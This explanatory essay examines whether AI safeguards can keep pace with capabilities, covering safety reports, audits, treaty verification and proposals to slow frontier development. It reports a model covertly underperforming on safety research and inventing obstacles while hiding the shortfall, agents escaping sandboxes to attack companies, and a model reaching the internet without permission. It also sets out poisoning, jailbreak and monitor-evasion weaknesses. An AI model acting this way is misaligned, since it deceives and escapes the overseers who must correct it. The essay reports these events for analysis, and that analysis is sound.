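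Most of these studies measure what a rule costs and leave out some or all of what it prevents. The researchers generally acknowledge this. Janßen and colleagues present their figures as a cost for policymakers to weigh against the benefits of privacy. They found a modest improvement in privacy, with the share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions falling from about 50% to 44%, but didn't put a value on it. Aghion and colleagues write that they "priced out" the costs of the French rules, and that there could still be a net benefit if people value job security very highly.

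Counting the benefits of regulation can change whether it seems worthwhile. The London School of Economics reports that environmental regulations slightly reduce jobs and productivity, but their benefits "often vastly outweigh the costs", mainly because cleaner air makes people healthier. Researchers can measure these health benefits because air pollution harms many people every year.

The benefit of preventing rare disasters is much harder to measure. Suppose an AI rule costs $1 billion a year in lost products. It prevents a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would do $200 billion of damage. The rule saves an average of $2 billion a year, twice its cost. But even without the rule, there is a 90% chance that ten years would pass with no disaster. An economist who compared a country that had the rule with one that didn't over those ten years would most likely report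 $10 billion in costs and no benefit.

If the yearly chance of disaster were only 0.1%, the rule would save an average of $200 million a year and wouldn't be worth having. Ten years without a disaster would then be 99% likely, so they would do very little to show which of the two estimates was right.

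## How experts judge the feasibility of safeguards

When data can't show how likely a disaster is, governments often ask experts to judge. Experts can combine laboratory tests, incidents and theory, which no single study does. But their judgment is limited by the evidence they had, and evidence about AI goes out of date within months.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues took comments from outside specialists, a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decided the final content, used evidence published before December 2025 and made no policy recommendations.

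Not all the contributors want a slowdown. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Contributors didn't have to agree with every conclusion, but well-informed critics helped produce the document.

The writers list 17 technical safeguards, with a strength and a weakness for each. They call only classifiers "very effective". They also rate training on human feedback, training against attacks, reading a model's written reasoning and sandboxing as effective, each with limits. Ten less familiar measures get mixed reviews:

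| Safeguard | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlearning", or further training that suppresses a dangerous ability | Targets one subject | Can be easy to undo and can damage other abilities |
| Training on several viewpoints | Makes a model less one-sided | People still disagree about the right balance |
| Studying a model's inner workings, or proving facts about it mathematically | Could give stronger assurance of safety | Depends on assumptions and rarely matches other methods |
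| Monitoring chips | Shows who is running which computations | Misses some threats and may need special hardware |
| Monitoring a model's internal computations | An efficient way to look for deception | Not yet reliable |
| Human sign-off | Essential in some dangerous settings | People trust machines too much and decide slowly |
| Marking a model so that others can identify it | Helps investigators | Altering the model can defeat it |
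| Working out which model came from which | Shows how open-weight models spread | A full map would be a huge project |
| Watermarks and file labels | Make AI-generated content easier to recognize | People can remove or forge them |
| Detectors for AI-generated content | Help when there is no watermark | Often unreliable |

These ratings have no numbers attached. A "very effective" classifier might let through 10% of harmful requests or 0.1%, which is a hundredfold difference.

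### Why no safeguard works everywhere

Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". One reason is that training covers only some of the situations a model will encounter, and even a model trained with perfect feedback can behave badly in an unfamiliar one. For example, chatbots are more likely to do something harmful in languages that were rare in their training data, so an attacker might get bomb instructions by asking in Swahili. However, leading models now resist most known tricks.

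If a developer trains a model until its written reasoning looks innocent, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning while still misbehaving. In that case, monitoring the reasoning finds nothing, and the developer is worse off than before the training.

Other safeguards make AI less useful or don't work at the necessary scale. Nobody can approve every answer from a chatbot with millions of users. Mathematical proofs of safety hold only if test conditions match real use, and researchers can't yet produce such proofs for large models. Experts disagree about how promising they are.

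Suppose a developer combines three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 100 in 1,000 do. Combining safeguards therefore helps most when they fail for different reasons, and measuring how much it helps requires testing them together.

Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence about how well safeguards work across real uses, partly because developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Developers train nearly every leading model to resist attacks, but they have made little use of mathematical proofs or studies of models' inner workings in their products. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a good safeguard protects nobody if a developer doesn't adopt it. In tests later that year, FAR.AI found large differences between companies.

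### The November update and what has changed since

A November 2025 update on safeguards to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that determined attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Adding as few as 250 malicious documents to a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. Developers could remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models by unlearning, but others could bring it back by retraining them on fewer than 100 examples.

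The update also cites some evidence that getting around safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building them. Later evidence is mixed. AISI's experts took much longer to break the biological safeguards on the newer of two systems, and Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper to run.

The update and the February edition reach nearly the same conclusions, but they share a chair, lead writers and much of their data on attacks, so the February edition adds little independent support for those conclusions.

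Several of its judgments already need revising. It called sandboxing effective, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked companies from supposedly secure internal environments. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents found their own way out. A sandbox that was secure enough for last year's models may fail to contain this year's more capable ones.

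The February edition also judged that AI systems lacked the ability to escape everyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents acted outside the company's control for days. People regained control, so the attack didn't disprove that judgment, but it does make it less reassuring. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones has also shrunk, from "less than one year" to perhaps three to seven months.

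### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. In its first findings, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) rated closed-model developers' ability to limit misuse as "currently insufficient" and open-weight developers' ability as "almost none". It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

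The lack of a guarantee is a weak objection by itself, since nobody can guarantee that an airplane won't crash. But airlines can estimate the risk from decades of crash records. The panel points out that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share.

The panel's website for the *Preliminary Report* gives its central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities", which is close to an argument for slowing development. The findings themselves are more cautious, describing capabilities as advancing faster than people can measure or govern them and the shortage of timely evidence as "serious but not insurmountable". Safeguards that are behind today might still catch up if companies and governments spent more on them.

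Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, has gone further when speaking for himself. When the findings came out, he said that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admit the risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions".

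*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports Bengio's argument that serious danger requires an AI system with a goal people didn't intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. Sandboxing is meant to remove the third condition, but an AI might persuade a person to let it out. Bengio therefore thinks it "almost certain" that some AI will get through our defenses if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

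This is a prediction about future systems, so good results from today's classifiers neither support nor refute it. Whether it comes true depends on how persuasive and capable AI becomes before researchers make progress on alignment, which nobody can yet measure.

### What auditors would need

An outside audit could replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

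| Level | What it involves | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, which relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly covers particular systems | Yes; a starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Even less taken on trust | Not yet |
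| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Auditors at the higher levels would need to see inside the models, follow how the company trains them and check how it uses its computing power. They would also read management records and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, some auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarize it for them.

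Brundage and colleagues identify four obstacles to auditing. Audits could turn into box-ticking, there are too few auditors, companies have weak incentives to hire them, and the technology for the top two levels doesn't exist yet. They suggest that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, and that a separate body should check the auditors and be able to revoke their accreditation.

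They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The paper has more than 40 authors, who don't all endorse every claim. Some work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now have evaluators at AI companies. They know what access an auditor needs, but their organizations would benefit from more demand for audits. Bengio is also an author, so his views influence all three of these assessments.

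Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues expect some to become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose automatic monitoring between full audits. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the tasks that models can do grows by about 60% in that time. An audit needn't delay development, but it may describe an outdated model by the time it is finished.

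### Checking an international agreement

Governments would have a harder job if they agreed to limit AI development and had to make sure that nobody cheated. For *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the research and talked to experts about how governments could check for cheating. They call their feasibility estimates rough.

| Method | What it would check | How close it is |
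|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Where the AI chips are | Possible immediately, if countries allow access |
| Chips that report their own location | Where the AI chips are | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the chips aren't training a large model together | Likely possible with minor changes to existing technology |
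| A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip | What the chip is computing | One version could take under two years to design and test |
| Repeating part of a declared computation | Whether a data center's records are true | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Secure computing for model tests | Whether inspectors tested the right model | Basic versions likely soon, but perhaps too weak against a major government |
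| AI designed to refuse to break the agreement | Many kinds of violation | A few years of research for current AI; possibly extremely hard for future AI |

The location method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's message within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than about 150 kilometers from the server. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else, so the chip also has to resist tampering.

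A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods they discuss require years of research, but inspectors can make up for missing technology. The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors into their most valuable data centers. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have enough political will to do this, so their study offers little evidence that governments would.

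Some problems would remain even with inspectors. A country could spread one training run over many sites with a few thousand chips each. Better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the agreement allowed. Confirming that inspectors tested the right model doesn't help much if the test can't show whether the model is dangerous.

### What researchers write about safeguards

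In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for common ground between AI safety, which concentrates on dangerous capabilities, and AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination. They collected 3,555 papers and found 163 that engaged seriously with both fields. About 69% of those discussed a theme that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh named "Technical protection is conditional, not sufficient".

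The figure is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it appears. The 163 papers are under 5% of the collection. A paper counted if it touched on the theme at all, and the two fields disputed this theme, or accepted it only with conditions, more often than any other. An AI model sorted the papers without an independent human check.

Adding one safeguard can weaken another, and testing each separately wouldn't reveal this. One paper found that methods for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalized groups. Another proved that making a model both robust and private is harder than making it only one of the two.

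### Forecasts and opinion polls

Whether safeguards can keep up also depends on how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues, working with forecasters and using four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically. If progress stalled, safeguards might catch up without new rules. METR's November measurements make a stall look less likely for now, but we can't use them to predict what will happen in 2029.

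Petitions are a poor way to find out what most experts think. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed the statement endorsing a coordinated slowdown, but nobody counted those who read it and disagreed. To measure expert opinion, a survey would have to ask a random sample of researchers the same question.

Public polls are usually designed to represent everyone, and 80% of US adults want safety rules even if AI then advances more slowly. But a question like this doesn't specify how much more slowly. Someone might accept a one-month delay to a chatbot and object to a five-year delay to a cancer drug. The question also assumes that safety rules slow development, which people who think safety and speed are compatible would deny. Pollsters could improve the question by naming a particular rule and delay, and asking half the sample about a longer delay to see how many people change their minds.

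Even a perfect poll would measure only what people are willing to accept. Airline passengers can say whether they would wait ten more minutes for a security check, but not whether the scanner detects explosives. Similarly, most people have no way of knowing whether a classifier stops a skilled attacker.

Polls are still useful for judging the downsides of safeguards, because how bad a delay is depends partly on how much people mind waiting. They are also evidence about the political will that Scher and Thiergart assume. A government is more likely to admit foreign inspectors if its voters would tolerate slower progress, although 80% support in a poll doesn't mean that 80% of people would change their vote over it.

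## The proposal to slow AI development so that safeguards can catch up

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety rules. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Some of them had long defended building at full speed, arguing that if a careful company stopped, careless ones would carry on without it. Anthropic made that argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause, but by September its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

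Amodei still thought a company shouldn't simply stop while its rivals carried on. But he had changed his view of how fast AI was improving and how much damage it could soon do.

### The letter from inside the companies

The employees published their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, about a week after OpenAI's staff realized that their agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The letter says AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

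The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), which is less than asking for a slowdown now. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried, but it doesn't show how many of them would accept a delay to their own next model.

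Some went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, feared that work on reducing the risks might not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that this is difficult because any company that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

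### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

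This is a forecast, and the attack doesn't confirm it, because the agents broke into a few organizations but were still very far from controlling the internet. METR's measurements of how fast AI is improving give the worry some basis, though they don't measure danger directly.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
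2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The later steps depend on the evaluators, who have to check whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit. Amodei admits that Anthropic's own risk reports can't do this job, however long they are, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) picks out this line as the most important in Amodei's essay for her own work on company disclosure.

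Amodei thinks researchers could use extra time much better now than in 2023, when studying models to learn about deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models sometimes cheat and attack other systems, so researchers can study that behavior directly and test ways to train it away. He thinks spending an extra year or two on this work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

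He isn't indifferent to what a delay would cost. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

### How pacing differs from a pause

In a pause, companies stop training more capable models. Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, means they keep training them but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders confirm that they have. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

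The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing differently, as moderating when AIs above a certain level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. A company that finished its safeguards early could go ahead under Amodei's definition, but would still have to wait under a limit on the date.

The leaders of several companies agreed with Amodei within hours. Parekh lists Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he also promised to bring in evaluators.

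*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put off the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. These delays partly answer the complaint that the companies were asking for a slowdown without delaying anything.

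### Five principles for a law

Amodei published a sequel on November 30 with five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | Closest measure in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model each time they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
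| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block releases, internal use and training | The voluntary 30-day federal review |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives evaluators employee-like access | METR's staff at Anthropic |
| A speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones | Anthropic's 14-day experiment |
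| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | No American law; Anthropic had a similar rule for itself until February |

The second principle is stronger than Anthropic's June framework, which suggested, among other limits, that an agency would need a listed violation before it could act. Under the second principle, the government could block a model because its risk to the public was unacceptable, as long as it followed a well-defined process. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

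The fifth principle would make every frontier company do roughly what Anthropic stopped promising to do alone.

Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These positions count somewhat against the suspicion that AI companies want regulation to escape liability or state law.

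At the same time, Anthropic itself delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search.

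These steps cost more than signing a letter, but Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and a limit, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei's waiting period instead limits how fast AI develops.

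### How the speed limit would work

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Anthropic's models have helped write code for filtering training data for years, which hardly anyone finds alarming. At the extreme, an AI system could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person taking part or understanding the result. Amodei thinks this "full" version may be possible soon and that no company should do it. His waiting period is meant to set a limit somewhere between these two cases.

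During the wait, researchers would go on working with their older model. The delay is therefore shorter than the waiting period, and its size depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the next generation takes six months of research with the old model, and a new model would make that research k times as fast. If the company has to wait w days before using the new model, it finishes later by

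delay = w × (1 − 1/k).

If the new model doubles the speed of research (k = 2), the research would take three months with the model available from the start and about four months with a 60-day wait, a delay of 30 days. If k is 10, the wait lengthens the research from 18 days to about 72. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the wait delays the next generation by about five days.

The rule is attractive because it slows ordinary progress only a little but slows an explosive acceleration a lot, so legislators don't have to know in advance which one they will face. It would also do little harm if Amodei is wrong, because a company loses nothing by not using a model that wouldn't have helped.

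Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and described it as a sign of competitive pressure. With k equal to 2, a 14-day wait adds seven days to each generation. Safety and security researchers can use the new model from the first day, which gives them a small head start.

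### Is AI really speeding up AI research?

Amodei's first reason for slowing down depends on this, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's November assessment found that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The speedup across all developers was smaller. METR compared the past year with the period before it, so its figure doesn't show whether progress jumped this summer, as Amodei says it did.

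By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of capabilities had risen with no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

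AI could write most of the code for a research project and still speed up the research much less than the coding. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73% as long as before, so the research is only about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the time goes into choosing experiments and waiting for them to run on a limited number of chips.

By late November, DeepMind's message had changed. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, for any AI help with research. AI could also contribute a lot while progress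 stays steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed because new ideas were getting harder to find.

An interview is weaker evidence than an index, and DeepMind produced both. METR is independent, but Anthropic redacted much of its best evidence. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. The evidence that it is doing so across the industry is weaker, and nobody has shown that the acceleration will continue until people are no longer needed.

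### Would safety research speed up too?

If AI accelerates all research equally, safeguards might keep pace without a slowdown. Developers could put thousands of AI researchers to work on alignment, just as they do on capabilities. Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes are an encouraging example, but they are an easy kind of safety work because an engineer can usually check whether a hole exists and whether a repair has closed it.

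OpenAI found a serious problem with this hope in its own flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research, without telling anyone that it was doing worse work.

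The model got about 38% less done when it thought the work was for safety. As a rough illustration, if the same shortfall applied to a model that doubled the speed of capabilities research, it would speed up safety research by only a quarter. The model's secrecy about the shortfall may matter more than the lost time, because a researcher who trusts its failed attempt might drop a promising safeguard.

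The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of them sound bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, which researchers do to test how well the monitors work. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An open refusal is also much easier to deal with, because a person can explain the task's purpose or do the work another way.

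This result comes from one company's model on one set of tasks, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the problem isn't inevitable. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behavior. A company that plans to rely on AI for safety research would need to run comparisons like this one on every new model, and a waiting period could reasonably be used for that.

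### Why don't the companies just slow down?

Sacks has replied to the companies that they can slow down voluntarily, without an antitrust waiver (an exemption from the laws that stop competitors from colluding).

He is right about a company acting alone. Antitrust law doesn't stop Anthropic from choosing to train a model in January instead of November. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their models, a court might see two rivals conspiring to restrict supply, whatever their reasons. Amodei's second step depends on such agreements, and he acknowledges that some of them would need government support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

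*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Sacks's advice, some of which the companies have taken, could therefore produce weeks of delay. It probably can't produce the year or two that Amodei wants, because a company that delayed that long alone would fall behind its rivals, as a careful team does in the race model when its rivals aren't careful.

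### Would China take the lead?

Amodei thinks the United States must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China continued at its present speed, a slowdown of a year or two in America alone would eliminate that lead.

He answers that the United States can slow China down as well. He wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and supports three bills in Congress for this purpose. He also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, holding back American models would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Nobody has shown how large this effect would be.

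China's reaction matters because the third step needs its cooperation. China has cooperated a little so far. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes American steps toward an incident hotline with China, which the White House announced in September during a Chinese state visit. But a hotline only helps governments talk after something has gone wrong, and no Chinese developer has signed the White House Accord.

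The American position also gives Beijing a reason to be suspicious. A Chinese official who hears that both countries should slow down while the United States restricts China's access to chips could easily conclude that the aim is to preserve an American lead. Amodei sees no contradiction because he thinks the controls provide time to negotiate, but they might also make the negotiation harder.

### What counts as self-improvement?

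Anyone setting a speed limit on self-improvement has to specify which uses of a model it forbids. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in a program that filters training data. The program might serve the current model, the next one and a safety project at once. Safety research is also hard to separate from other development, since training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

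The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is another weak point. A company could release ten upgrades that each improve a model by 5%, making it 63% better in total, but perhaps no single upgrade would be significant enough to trigger a wait. Someone also has to choose how to measure capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for a new measure based on perplexity, which usually measures how well a model predicts text.

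These problems are real but fairly ordinary. Tax authorities also have to decide which spending counts as research, and they do it with detailed guidance and some lawsuits. Compliance with a waiting period is also easier to check than compliance with most AI rules, because evaluators inside a company could read the records of who used which model on which day. To deal with companies splitting a large upgrade into ten small steps, the rule could measure the change since the last model that completed a wait instead of since the last upgrade.

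Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. It is easier to count chips than to determine what research is intended to do. But unless the cap also covered safety experiments, someone would again have to decide which research counted as safety research.

### Is a slowdown in one country enough?

The AI Futures Project objects that Amodei's measures are far too small. Lifland and his colleagues estimated how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

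| Measure | Delay to automated AI research (median) | Delay to nearly all white-collar work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They assumed, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. They also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the January model can use better methods than a November one would have.

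These estimates come from a model of future AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. By these estimates, Amodei's speed limit would provide perhaps two to five months of the extra year or two he hopes for. The rest would have to come from the fifth principle, or from regulators using their discretion to lengthen the wait.

Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. He calls it optimistic to assume that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, and even then six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

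Lifland views the experiment more favorably because it lets a company practice waiting. A company that has learned to withhold a new model from its researchers for 14 days should find it easier to do so for 90 days.

The numbers reflect a disagreement about how long alignment will take. A five-month delay would give researchers over a quarter of the time they need if alignment takes 18 more months, but it would hardly matter if alignment takes ten years. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than the American lead, and concludes that only an international agreement could provide that time. He would therefore pause first and negotiate with China from there. If the talks failed, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and President Trump's rejection of even a milder slowdown suggests that Amodei is right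 for now.

Britain has made the most recent attempt at an international agreement. On the day Amodei's sequel came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

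China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the Compact could bring the two most important countries into the same talks, but none of its four subjects is a limit on the speed of development. Independent checks could later help to verify such a limit, as Amodei's evaluators are meant to do inside companies. In Britain, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 agreed on the principles by the middle of 2027, AI models would by then be able to do tasks nearly four times as long as they can now, at the rate METR measured in November.
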